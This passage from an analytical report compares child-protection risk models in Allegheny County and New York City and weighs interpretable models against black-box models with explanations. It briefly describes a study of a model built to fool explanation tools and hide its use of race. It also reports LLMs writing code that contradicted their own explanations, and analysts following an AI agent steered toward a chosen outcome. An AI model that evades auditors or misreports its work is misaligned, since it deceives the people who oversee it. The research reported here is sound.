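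| **Idaho:** Medicaid budgets | State (secret), with a publisher's assessment (proprietary) | Fixed formula, built from past records | Bad data, no regular testing and a weak appeals process | People could not contest cuts, and the faults stayed hidden until a lawsuit |
| **Arkansas:** home care hours | Research network, with a private company's software | Fixed rules, described in published research | Coding errors and the state's choice of hours for each group | Unexplained results let the errors last until a lawsuit |
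| **Netherlands:** SyRI | State (secret) | Undisclosed; the state denied that it was self-learning | Wide data-sharing with too few safeguards | Neither the people scored nor the court could check the system |
| **Netherlands:** childcare benefits | State (secret) | Learned model | Harsh repayment rules, unfounded accusations of fraud and use of nationality | Applicants could not detect or challenge the discrimination |

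## Whether publicly built models do better in Allegheny County and New York City

Allegheny County and New York City are a good test of whether public ownership leads to openness, because both score families in child protection and neither has a vendor with a trade secret to defend. Allegheny has published most of what an outsider would need to criticise its model, but New York has published very little. Much of what outsiders know about New York's model comes from documents that a news organisation had to request.

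### How Allegheny commissioned its model

In 2014, Allegheny County used a foundation's support to run a competition to build its model and chose a university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. A contractor in that position might have claimed the weights as a trade secret, but the county got a model it could document publicly and share with its critics.

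The county also asked two ethicists to review the planned design: Eileen Gambrill, who taught at Berkeley, and Tim Dare, from the University of Auckland. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) records that they saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure" and that the county agreed. This argument depends heavily on what the tool predicts. An agency may have a duty to use the best available prediction of harm to a child, but it is less obvious that it has a duty to use the best prediction of what a judge will do. The review also could have been more independent, since one of the developers worked at Dare's university. The county's published response dates from April 2017, eight months after screeners began using the tool, so it came too late to inform a public debate about whether to launch it.

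Allegheny County asked for bids to evaluate its screening tool in December 2015 and hired a Stanford University team in early 2016, before the launch, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A separate firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, studied how the launch went and how staff reacted. The timing counts in Allegheny's favour because an agency that hires evaluators only after seeing early results can steer them toward questions likely to produce flattering answers.

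The version that went live in August 2016 predicted both whether a child would be reported again and whether the child would be removed from home. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director in the county's human services department, told the Associated Press (2017) that the researchers had built the best model the county's data allowed for both outcomes. The rebuilt version dropped the prediction of another report, and its developers published their reasons. It also no longer used some of the public benefits variables that Eubanks had criticised. The ACLU attributes that change to the format of the data, so her criticism may not have influenced it.

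Even in Allegheny, it is hard to tell which version was in use at a given time. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates the second version to December 2018, while *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) dates it to November 2018. The 2026 paper also dates the third version to July 2019, but the ACLU describes the model that the county was using in July 2021 as an update of the second. A dated public list of versions would settle the matter with very little effort. Without one, a parent's lawyer could study the wrong version's weights.

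### What changed after screeners got the score

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Stanford evaluators Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) first compared trends before and after the tool's launch, using 17 months of follow-up. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Investigations became more accurate, particularly for white children, but part of the gain faded. The number of accurately closed reports fell slightly, according to Child Welfare Monitor, and the evaluators found no large or consistent differences in outcomes between racial groups. The effects were modest, though supporters had hoped the tool would transform screening and opponents had feared it would worsen racial disparities.

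The same researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, later examined the rebuilt model in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). They compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county had any such tool. They concentrated on reports that mostly allege neglect, because screeners can choose whether to investigate those. For comparison, they also followed reports of abuse, which Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate whatever the score.

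The share of neglect reports that screeners investigated rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because of the high-risk default. Removals within 180 days of an investigated neglect report fell by 2.7 points, but they also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the score played no part in the decision. The difference, about 1.2 points, is a rough estimate of the effect of the tool and the rules around it. Children whose reports screeners closed were 1.4 points less likely than before to have another report within 180 days, which is some reassurance that screeners were not closing more dangerous cases.

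Contrary to the county's hopes, the share of investigated children whose cases it accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, even though screeners were sending investigators higher-scoring families, who should have been more likely to need services. Acceptance also fell after abuse reports, so changes in policy probably explain part of the drop.

The evaluators warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that came with it, or say what would have happened without COVID-19. The pandemic overlapped with about a year of the 17-month period they studied, and the county widened its rule for closing low-risk reports in the first month of that period. The county had no structured risk assessment before 2016, as its human services department notes in *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. The evaluations therefore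 compare the model with unaided judgement, and a county that already uses a checklist might gain less from the same model.

### How much the racial gap in removals narrowed

The most striking claim in the tool's favour is in the same county summary, which reports that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white removal rates among investigated reports from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points, a fall of 73%. The figures match those in a draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose an interest in a data consulting company. That is a reason to examine their method closely, and they describe it in enough detail for others to do so.

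They measured how the gap between neglect reports involving Black children and those involving white children changed after August 2016, then subtracted any change in the same gap among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect. This removes the influence of anything that changed both gaps equally, such as a general effort by caseworkers to remove fewer Black children. The method fails if something other than the tool changed the gap for neglect reports alone.

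The 73% figure is hard to interpret because it covers only investigated reports, and the tool changes which reports screeners investigate. Suppose a county investigates 100 reports involving Black children, and 10 lead to a removal. A new tool then leads screeners to investigate 25 more reports, none of which leads to a removal. The removal rate falls from 10% to 8%, and the racial gap appears to narrow by two points, but the same number of children have been removed and 25 more families have been investigated. The 2023 draft acknowledges that something like this may have happened, but also suggests another explanation, that earlier investigations allowed some families to get help before a removal became necessary.

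The version published in July 2026 avoids this problem by counting removals among all neglect reports, including those that screeners closed. It also leaves out reports from October 2019 onward to keep the pandemic from distorting the results. On this measure, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points from about 3.5, or 48%. This is the better estimate, and the effect is still large, but it is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% range from no reduction to nearly closing the gap. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports gives a more precise estimate of 1.9 points, but it cannot rule out other causes.

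The revised paper also found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children about 11 points more often than those involving white children. The overall improvement shrank over the following years but lasted among families with scores of 18 to 20, where the default rule seems to account for most of it. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a model without such a rule may have different effects, so an agency that copied Allegheny's weights but left screeners free to ignore high scores should not expect the same results.

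The share of reports that screeners closed and that then led to a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. This suggests that the tool narrowed the racial gap by bringing proportionally more high-risk white families into the system. People who worry mainly about missed danger will welcome that, but those who think agencies already investigate too many families might not count it as progress.

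### What the ACLU found in the county's data

In July 2021 Allegheny County gave the ACLU's researchers case records from 2010 to 2014, the weights for more than one version of its model, and three months of scores from early 2021. The researchers published their audit in 2023.

The ACLU's most useful finding concerns how children's scores are combined into one household result, a rule that does not appear in the model's weights. When the ACLU scored children individually, most scores went to similar percentages of Black and non-Black families. But the screener sees only a household result, which depends on the highest-scoring child. In the ACLU's example, a five-year-old alleged victim scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18. The screener would see a high-risk label because of the oldest child, whom nobody had named as a victim. In the test data, this rule labelled 33% of Black households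 high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size does not account for the difference, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

The developers had mostly reported accuracy child by child. The tool sometimes performed worse when the ACLU measured it household by household, which is how screeners use it. An outsider with only the published accuracy figures would have missed this.

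The ACLU also retrained the model without certain records. Juvenile probation records appeared in 27% of Black households and 9% of others, but removing all the probation variables lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every variable that recorded whether someone had ever been in jail, on probation or eligible for certain benefits had the same effect. Since leaving these variables out would barely have lowered the AUC, keeping them was more a policy choice than a technical necessity. However, leaving them out would not have made the tool much more equal. In the largest households, the gap between Black and other families in the rate of recommended investigations shrank only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

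The disability findings are similar. The researchers found records that differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with behavioural health services. That history raised some scores by as much as three points out of 20 but did not change others. An increase of three points can turn a 15 into an 18, which triggers an investigation by default. Removing the behavioural health records also left the AUC almost unchanged.

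The ACLU's 33% and 20% are compatible with the evidence that the tool narrowed racial gaps. The ACLU measured how often the model would flag each group, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how decisions changed once screeners had the tool. A model can flag Black families more often than white families and still reduce the disparity, if unaided screeners treated the two groups even more unequally. The before-and-after evidence is therefore better for deciding whether to withdraw the model, though the ACLU's is more useful for deciding how to improve it.

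### How the county answered its critics

Allegheny County's record of replying to critics is mixed. It let Eubanks into the agency while she was researching her book, then posted a rebuttal in January 2018 that accused her of "numerous inaccuracies", according to an older version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The ACLU asked the county twice in early 2023 to comment on the audit and had received no reply by publication. When the audit came out, the ACLU noted that the version of the tool then in use included variables for mental health diagnoses. The county's openness had let outsiders document a possible fault, but nothing required the county to fix it or explain why it would not.

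The county engaged more usefully with another group, which had analysed how call screeners affected racial disparities. In April 2022 county staff told the researchers that the county's own analysis used a different dataset, and sent them a new one eight days later. The researchers reran their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Critics were then better placed than outsiders in Illinois, because they and the county could at least argue about the same records.

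A 2022 Associated Press investigation of the tool added pressure that the technical documents had not. The article, which the Pulitzer Center republished, cited a study estimating that if the tool alone had decided which reports to investigate, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of all other children. The county has never used the tool that way, so the estimate is better evidence about the model than about what happened to families.

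In January 2023 the Associated Press (AP) reported, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that the US Justice Department had been scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. Several people had filed civil rights complaints the previous autumn. Two sources said lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had cited the AP's investigation when urging them to complain, according to ABC 17 News. Youth Today reported that a county spokesman would not answer detailed questions about the inquiry or the ACLU's criticisms.

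The outcome of the inquiry is unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) still described the scrutiny only as reported by journalists. It also mentions the developers' defence that variables linked to disability might be justifiable because they make predictions more accurate. The ACLU's retraining considerably weakens that defence for the behavioural health variables it tested, since the model ranked cases almost as well without them. A court would have to consider more than the AUC, and the department's silence is neither a finding of discrimination nor a clearance.

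### New York's in-house model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services built its model without a contractor. Its Office of Research Analytics launched the model in 2018 to choose which open investigations senior specialists should review. The agency opens tens of thousands of investigations a year, but its specialists can review only 200 or 300 a month. A specialist who reviews a flagged case may tell the investigators to interview relatives or teachers, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (May 2025).

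New York City's model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Severe harm is closer to what an agency cares about than court-ordered removal, which Allegheny's model predicts, but it is also much rarer. The variables include the mother's age, the number and ages of the children, the caretakers' physical and mental health, the family's neighbourhood, and the length in minutes of calls to the agency about a child.

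The agency's own technical audit found that the tool predicted past cases of harm better than its earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under a year old or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. This is a fair argument for the tool, since specialists can review only a small share of cases and somebody has to pick them. But according to the audit, the model's predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the training data probably contained "implicit and systemic biases", and that geographic variables could partly stand in for race, which the model does not use directly.

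The agency deserves some credit for writing down these candid admissions. But the public learned of them only because The Markup requested the audit under public records law and published its findings, seven years after the tool's launch. Until then, several child welfare lawyers and advocates in the city had not known the tool existed. The agency did not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flagged a case.

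New York City requires its agencies to list their automated tools in annual reports, and the Administration for Children's Services listed this model and a related one. The brief entries met the requirement, but even people who knew about the tool did not know which factors went into a score. In 2023 the state comptroller concluded that the city did not have "an effective AI governance framework". A rule that requires only a list is easy to satisfy, and it gives an agency no particular reason to publish an audit it has already written.

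New York also lacks Allegheny's evidence on effects. The agency told The Markup that it had not studied whether the extra reviews changed case outcomes, including whether children left home, and that an experiment was not feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because the agency could vary the reviews only among borderline cases and still review the highest-scoring families. Even without an experiment, it could compare families who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the review. Rittenhouse and colleagues are already studying families near Allegheny's high-risk threshold in much this way.

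The agency's spokesperson said that audits check whether the model performs similarly across racial groups, but the results have not been published. In Allegheny, the ACLU found that the household rule produced a disparity that the scores of individual children mostly did not show. New York's model may not have a comparable problem, but outsiders can't check without the agency's data.

Washington's interviews with parents and Defector's reporting, both from 2026, describe continuing concern about the city's models. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the agency has changed its practice since May 2025 and begun telling families, lawyers or caseworkers about flags.

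### What ownership made possible

| | Allegheny County | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | University researchers under contract | The agency's own analysts |
| **Decision** | Whether to investigate a report | Which open investigations get an extra review |
| **Target outcome** | Court-ordered removal within two years | Severe harm to a child |
| **What the agency disclosed** | Methods, variables and evaluations, with weights and data for researchers | Brief entries in annual reports, and an audit after a records request |
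| **Evidence on effects** | Two commissioned evaluations and a later academic study | None, according to the agency in 2025 |
| **How outsiders found possible faults** | They tested the model on the county's data | They read the agency's audit |

Public ownership helped in New York because the agency had written the audit itself, so no vendor could claim that the document was proprietary. Ohio's officials made that claim about the records from their pilot of Eckerd's tool. But someone in New York still had to learn that the model existed, ask for the right document and publish the answer. In Allegheny, critics could begin with the methods and weights, so they reached more specific conclusions. The ACLU could say how many points a behavioural health record added to a score, while New York's audit included a warning about bias but not the information readers needed to measure it.

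The comparison supports the claims that publishing a model produces scrutiny and that owning it makes publication easier. It does not show that an agency must own a model to publish it, because neither place tried a vendor whose contract required full disclosure. Allegheny's use of outside developers suggests that the terms of the contract may matter more than who employs the statisticians.

Results from two agencies can't show that openness makes a model safer or fairer. Allegheny and New York score families at different stages and predict different events, and either difference could explain a gap in results. Allegheny also has unusually rich linked records and leaders who invited attention from the start. Those leaders might have run a careful programme even if they had published nothing. Los Angeles County, which began piloting a model in 2021, offers little independent confirmation because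 largely the same researchers built its model and Allegheny's.

Agencies may also be more willing to publish when they expect favorable results. California began piloting a hotline model in 2016 and later abandoned it. According to The Markup, a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. The public learned of that report because The Imprint, a child welfare news outlet, obtained a copy.

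## Whether an explainable model predicts less well

Allegheny County could release its model's weights because the developers had chosen a regression, which can be written as a list of variables with a weight for each. They had also tried methods that produce no such list. If those methods find many more of the children in danger, a county that insists on an explainable model will miss some of those children. The ethicists who reviewed Allegheny's plans thought it would be wrong not to use the most accurate measure of risk. Developers can measure whether making a model more interpretable reduces its accuracy, as many people assume, and by how much.

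### How interpretable models work

Logistic regression starts from a baseline and adds a fixed amount for each fact about a family. It does the adding in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An invented model that predicts a child's removal from home might look like this:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.0 + 0.4 \times (\text{earlier reports}) + 0.9 \times (\text{earlier placement})$$

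A child with three earlier reports and an earlier placement in foster care scores −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.9. The model converts that score to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.9), or about 29%. Without the placement, the score is −1.8 and the probability is about 14%. Anyone with a calculator can check that the placement roughly doubled this child's estimated risk.

Even here, an explanation needs care, because a placement multiplies the odds by about 2.5 for every child but adds different amounts to the probability. It adds 15 percentage points for the child with three reports and only 6 for a child with none, whose risk goes from about 5% to 11%. A caseworker who learned that "a placement adds 15 points" would overestimate its effect for the child with no reports.

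A points-based score uses small whole numbers so that people can add it up in their heads. The invented model could become one point per report and two for a placement. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding a finished regression like this tends to make it less accurate, and she prefers algorithms that search directly for the best whole numbers. One score she presents estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, using five yes-or-no items about age and past arrests. The estimated risk is 11.9% for a total of −1 and 95.3% for a total of 4.

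Additive models replace each fixed weight with a curve. Risk might climb steeply between the first report and the third and then level off, which a single weight per report cannot show. The model adds up the heights of the curves, and a person can look at each curve separately. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of deaths from pneumonia in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Doctors who saw the curve could correct it. A neural network trained on the same records would probably have learned the same dangerous pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the network.

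All these models add up separate effects, so they can miss facts that matter only in combination, unless the developer includes a term for the combination. Random forests find combinations automatically, as does XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If complex models do predict better from case records, this is the most likely reason.

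### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, like a child's age or number of earlier reports. She argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data when the variables are properly prepared. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in tasks such as recognising images. Most child protection models use structured records, so her argument should apply to them.

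She also thinks the usual comparisons underrate interpretable models, because they test every method once on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and reprocessing the data.

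Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. For a form with 130 answers, the figure would be about 73% if the errors were independent.

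The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that its formula would probably be interpretable if the vendor published it. The three rules therefore matched a model that was secret but not particularly complex. Stronger evidence for her view comes from studies that found standard machine learning and interpretable methods about equally accurate at predicting many kinds of reoffending. But Rudin develops interpretable methods herself, and results about defendants may not carry over to families.

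Rudin argues that agencies end up with black boxes partly for commercial reasons, since a company would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She also admits that a good interpretable model takes more computing and more expert work, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build one. An agency cannot know whether its black box predicts better unless it has tried an interpretable model, and most people who use machine learning never attempt one, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 tutorial that Rudin co-wrote.

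### What Shapley values leave out

An agency could instead use a complex model and explain each score afterwards. A common way to do this relies on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work among partners. Applied to a risk score, the partners are the facts in a family's record and the proceeds are the points they add. The method brings in the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how far the score moves when each one arrives. The average movement is that fact's share. For fact *i* out of *n*, the formula is:

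$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all the facts, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only the facts in *S*.

Suppose a family would score 40 with both a parent's jail record and an earlier report, but 10 with only one or neither. The jail record adds nothing if it is counted first and 30 points if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 15. The earlier report's share is also 15. The shares add up to the 30-point difference, but they don't show that neither fact affects the score without the other.

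If a father proved that the jail record belonged to someone else, his score would fall from 40 to 10, not to the 25 he would expect after reading that the record added 15 points. The explanation would be exactly the same for a model in which each fact simply adds 15 points, where his score would fall to 25. An analyst can calculate separate values for pairs of facts, but 126 variables make 7,875 pairs.

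Additive models don't have this problem, because each fact's share on the model's own scale is its own term compared with the average. But anyone with the model can read that term directly. The explanation is therefore least reliable where people need it most, in models where facts interact strongly.

Most models also cannot run with facts missing, so explanation software fills the gaps with values from other families. This can create an impossible record, such as a child with three reports in the past year but none ever. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that scored defendants entirely by race, but detected the artificial cases that explanation software generates and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanations often pointed to an irrelevant variable and hid the role of race. The trick worked to some extent against both Shapley values and LIME, another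 popular method, but better against LIME.

Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. Rudin observes that one model can reproduce another's predictions while using different information. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to explain them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race can appear to matter in a simple model that misrepresents how the scores depend on age. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which used only scores and arrests.

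She also argues that if an explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases, people cannot trust it or the model behind it. That seems too strong, because developers could still use such an explanation to look for suspicious variables. But it would be a poor basis for telling a mother why an investigator had come, because neither she nor the caseworker would know whether it was wrong in her case.

### Simple and complex models in Allegheny County

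Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) appears to offer strong evidence for complex models. In early 2017, a few months after the tool's launch, the developers tested a random forest with about 730 variables. Its AUC for predicting removals was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the regression. If the county had flagged the quarter of cases that each model scored riskiest, the forest would have caught 77% of the later removals and the regression 58%. The developers recommended showing screeners a flag from the forest next to the regression score, although they admitted they could not clearly explain why the forest scored one person above another.

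Most of that advantage probably came from a faulty split that put siblings in both the training and test records, so that a flexible model could in effect memorise families. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, don't say that the split inflated the forest's result. But they used the same number of investigated records, 46,503, and after they corrected the split, the forest's AUC was 0.77. The AUC of a copy of the county's regression dropped much less, to 0.74.

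| Model | Early 2017 | 2018, corrected split | 2019 rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| County's regression | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Plain regression on all variables | not reported | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | not reported | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Complex models still predicted better in the corrected test on 14,417 held-out records. XGBoost scored 0.80. Among the riskiest quarter of cases, it caught 61% of later removals, compared with 54% for the copy of the regression, and produced slightly fewer false alarms.

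The gap had disappeared by the 2019 rebuild. On 13,577 held-out records, the AUC was 0.760 for LASSO regression, 0.763 for the random forest and 0.758 for XGBoost, each with a margin of error of about 0.012. Of the reports that the county's high-risk rule flagged, 47.6% were followed by a removal with both LASSO and the random forest, and 46.2% with XGBoost.

It isn't clear why the gap closed. The developers had added details of the allegation and birth records, dropped public benefits data and lost many of the behavioural health variables. They had also switched to LASSO for choosing variables, which may have mattered most. A plain regression on the same 2019 data had an AUC of only 0.64, presumably because it gave weight to hundreds of overlapping variables and fitted the noise in them. The largest difference in the 2019 test was between this regression and the LASSO one. A developer who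 had compared XGBoost with the plain regression alone would have concluded that choosing an interpretable model lowers AUC by 12 points.

Accuracy was only one of the county's reasons for choosing LASSO. The developers thought a set of weights would be easier to put into use than hundreds of linked trees, which are difficult to debug. LASSO's flags were also about equally informative for Black children and other children. A flagged Black child was 3.1 times as likely to be removed as an unflagged Black child, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. For XGBoost the ratios were 2.5 and 3.3, so its flags were less informative about Black children.

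The complex models did better at picking out safe cases. LASSO's low-risk rule covered 4.1% of reports, and 7.6% of those led to a removal. XGBoost's covered 2.9%, and 4.4% of those led to a removal. These groups are small, but a county worried mainly about closing reports too readily might reasonably care about the difference.

The county's tests support the claim that a model it can write down and publish may predict as well as one it can't, but they don't show that a model short enough for a screener to read would do as well. The developers wrote of their first regression that "even researchers cannot interpret" its variables and weights, because so many of the variables overlap. The 126-variable LASSO model has much the same problem.

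The shortest rules the developers tried did badly. One flagged any report involving someone with at least two other reports in the past year. It flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of the children in them were removed within two years. When the regression flagged the same number of reports, 27% of the children were removed, though the faulty split may have inflated that figure. But these short rules were rules of thumb. Rudin recommends a short score that an algorithm has chosen as the best available, and the county's published tests do not include one.

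### Results from other families and other tools

In the Fragile Families Challenge, a regression with four variables predicted nearly as well as the best models from 160 research teams. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. The teams had survey data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's first nine years. They used any method they liked to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Their best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Three of the regression's variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

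The organisers had data that few agencies could match, so a lack of variables does not explain the poor predictions. Much of what happens to a family may not be foreseeable from its past. The result does not settle the question for child protection, though, because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, compared with 32,000 training records in Allegheny, and complex methods generally need more data. Removal may also be easier to predict than grades, because the agency that keeps the records helps decide whether a child is removed.

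An English trial published the same year used the written reports and assessments in social workers' files. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built 24 models with four councils to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a case would escalate after a council had decided to take no further action. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the models reached the researchers' standard for success, an average precision of 0.65, though ten had an AUC above 0.65. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

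Those errors are a good reason not to let such a model close cases. But the standard was demanding. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds, and guessing scores roughly the base rate, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes, so a model could do several times better than guessing and still fail. The trial did not settle whether complexity helps, but it does show that processing the text by computer was not enough to overcome rare outcomes and limited records.

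The most recent pooled evidence is about tools that people mostly fill in by hand. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) combined 28 studies of 27 tools, with 136,700 participants, and found an average AUC of 0.69. Tools that guide a professional's judgement without replacing it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.66 for tools that calculate a score by formula and 0.58 for checklists based on expert opinion. Tools with more questions did not predict significantly better.

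The review's results are mildly encouraging for short tools. Its ranking of the tools is less certain, because the studies covered different populations and outcomes, and an earlier meta-analysis ranked formula-based tools first. Only one tool in the review ran on a computer, a New Zealand model with 132 variables and an AUC of 0.76. The review therefore can't show whether a complex statistical model predicts better than a simple one.

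### Models that read case notes

The English trial predates the language models that now make written notes much easier to use, so it is a poor guide to what a model could learn from such notes today. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes two recent studies with differing results, neither about child protection. In one, researchers predicting housing placements improved both accuracy and measures of fairness by training a language model on summaries of outreach workers' notes. In the other, language models generally predicted reoffending less well than traditional models. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) used case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency to study how workers set and met goals for families, not to predict risk.

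If notes turn out to improve predictions, the case for complex models will be stronger for notes than for structured records. A note may mention that a child flinched when a parent came in, which no database column would capture. It also contains a caseworker's impressions, and a model could learn to repeat her prejudices in a way that is hard to detect. A developer could keep some of the benefit by using a language model to extract specific facts from the notes, such as whether anyone mentioned a weapon, and putting those facts into an additive model. People could then check each fact against the note.

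Analysts also ask language models to write the code for conventional risk models, and Zhang and Coston tested how well the resulting models suit their purpose. A hotline screener needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the report is closed. Past records mix closed reports with investigated ones, and some investigated children did well because their families got help. As with the asthma patients, a model trained on all the records may mistake such families for low-risk ones and lead a screener to close the next report like theirs.

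The remedy is simple if the records include everything that affected both the screeners' decisions and the outcomes, and if screeners closed some reports of every kind. The developer trains the model only on closed reports, or gives those reports suitable weights. The first condition is doubtful for a hotline, since screeners hear things in a call that never reach the database.

Zhang and Coston gave 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the problem, a list of variables and ten sample rows, and asked for code. Without further guidance, none of the six models they tested first, in August 2026, produced suitable code for child welfare. The five newer models did so in 23% of responses. In 86 of 150 responses, the newer models' explanations mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but their code did not account for it. When the researchers specified the target, the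 key assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the code was suitable. For the newer models, a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough to get suitable code.

A county whose analyst lets a language model choose the target could therefore get a readable regression that predicts the wrong outcome. The analyst may not object. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly told their AI agent to favour. Comparing AUCs would not reveal the error, because a model can predict the recorded outcome very well and still mislead a screener.

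Allegheny's model was trained only on investigated reports, so it estimates the chance of removal once an investigation has begun, not the danger of closing a report without investigating. A random forest trained on the same records would have the same fault. If the method is published, outsiders can at least see which reports the developers used.

### When a complex model could justify its opacity

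Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that a better interpretable model is impossible. It would also force developers to try building an interpretable model. However, a vendor could still make its product look good by comparing it with a badly fitted regression, like Allegheny's plain one.

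A fair comparison would use the same records for every method, keep siblings together in either the training or the test data, and include a test on records from a later year that weren't used to train any of the models. It would also report results as numbers of children at the threshold where the agency acts. A county's leaders can discuss whether catching seven more of every hundred later removals justifies using a score that nobody can fully explain, while an AUC of 0.80 rather than 0.74 means little to them. A difference of half a point, which is well within the margin of error in Allegheny's tests, would not justify it.

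The gain must also be in predicting an outcome that matters. Allegheny's developers compared how closely their four models were linked to later deaths and near-deaths, and found no significant difference. If a complex model is better only at predicting what judges will do, its advantage may come from fitting the courts' habits more closely.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that separates objections about accuracy from other objections: imagine an oracle that predicts perfectly which children will be removed from their homes. The county would still not know whether removal was the right outcome to predict, why a family was heading toward it or what help might prevent it. But the researchers also note that an interpretable model answers "why" only in a limited sense, because its weights describe correlations, not causes. An agency that gives up accuracy for interpretability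 gets a score it can check and contest, but not an explanation of what is wrong in the family.

A complex model can also be useful without scoring anyone. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out how accurate predictions can be. In Allegheny's 2017 test, the forest caught 24% of later removals that the regression missed, while the regression caught only 5% that the forest missed. Developers can study the cases behind such a gap. They may find a leak between the training and test records, as probably happened there, or a combination of facts to add to the regression. If the gap remains after that work and also appears when the models are tested against injuries to children, the county would have a serious argument for using the complex model.

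## Whether explanations help caseworkers decide

One argument for explainable models is that a caseworker who understands a score will use it better. Researchers have studied caseworkers using risk scores in several American counties, but few of these studies tested explanations of the scores.

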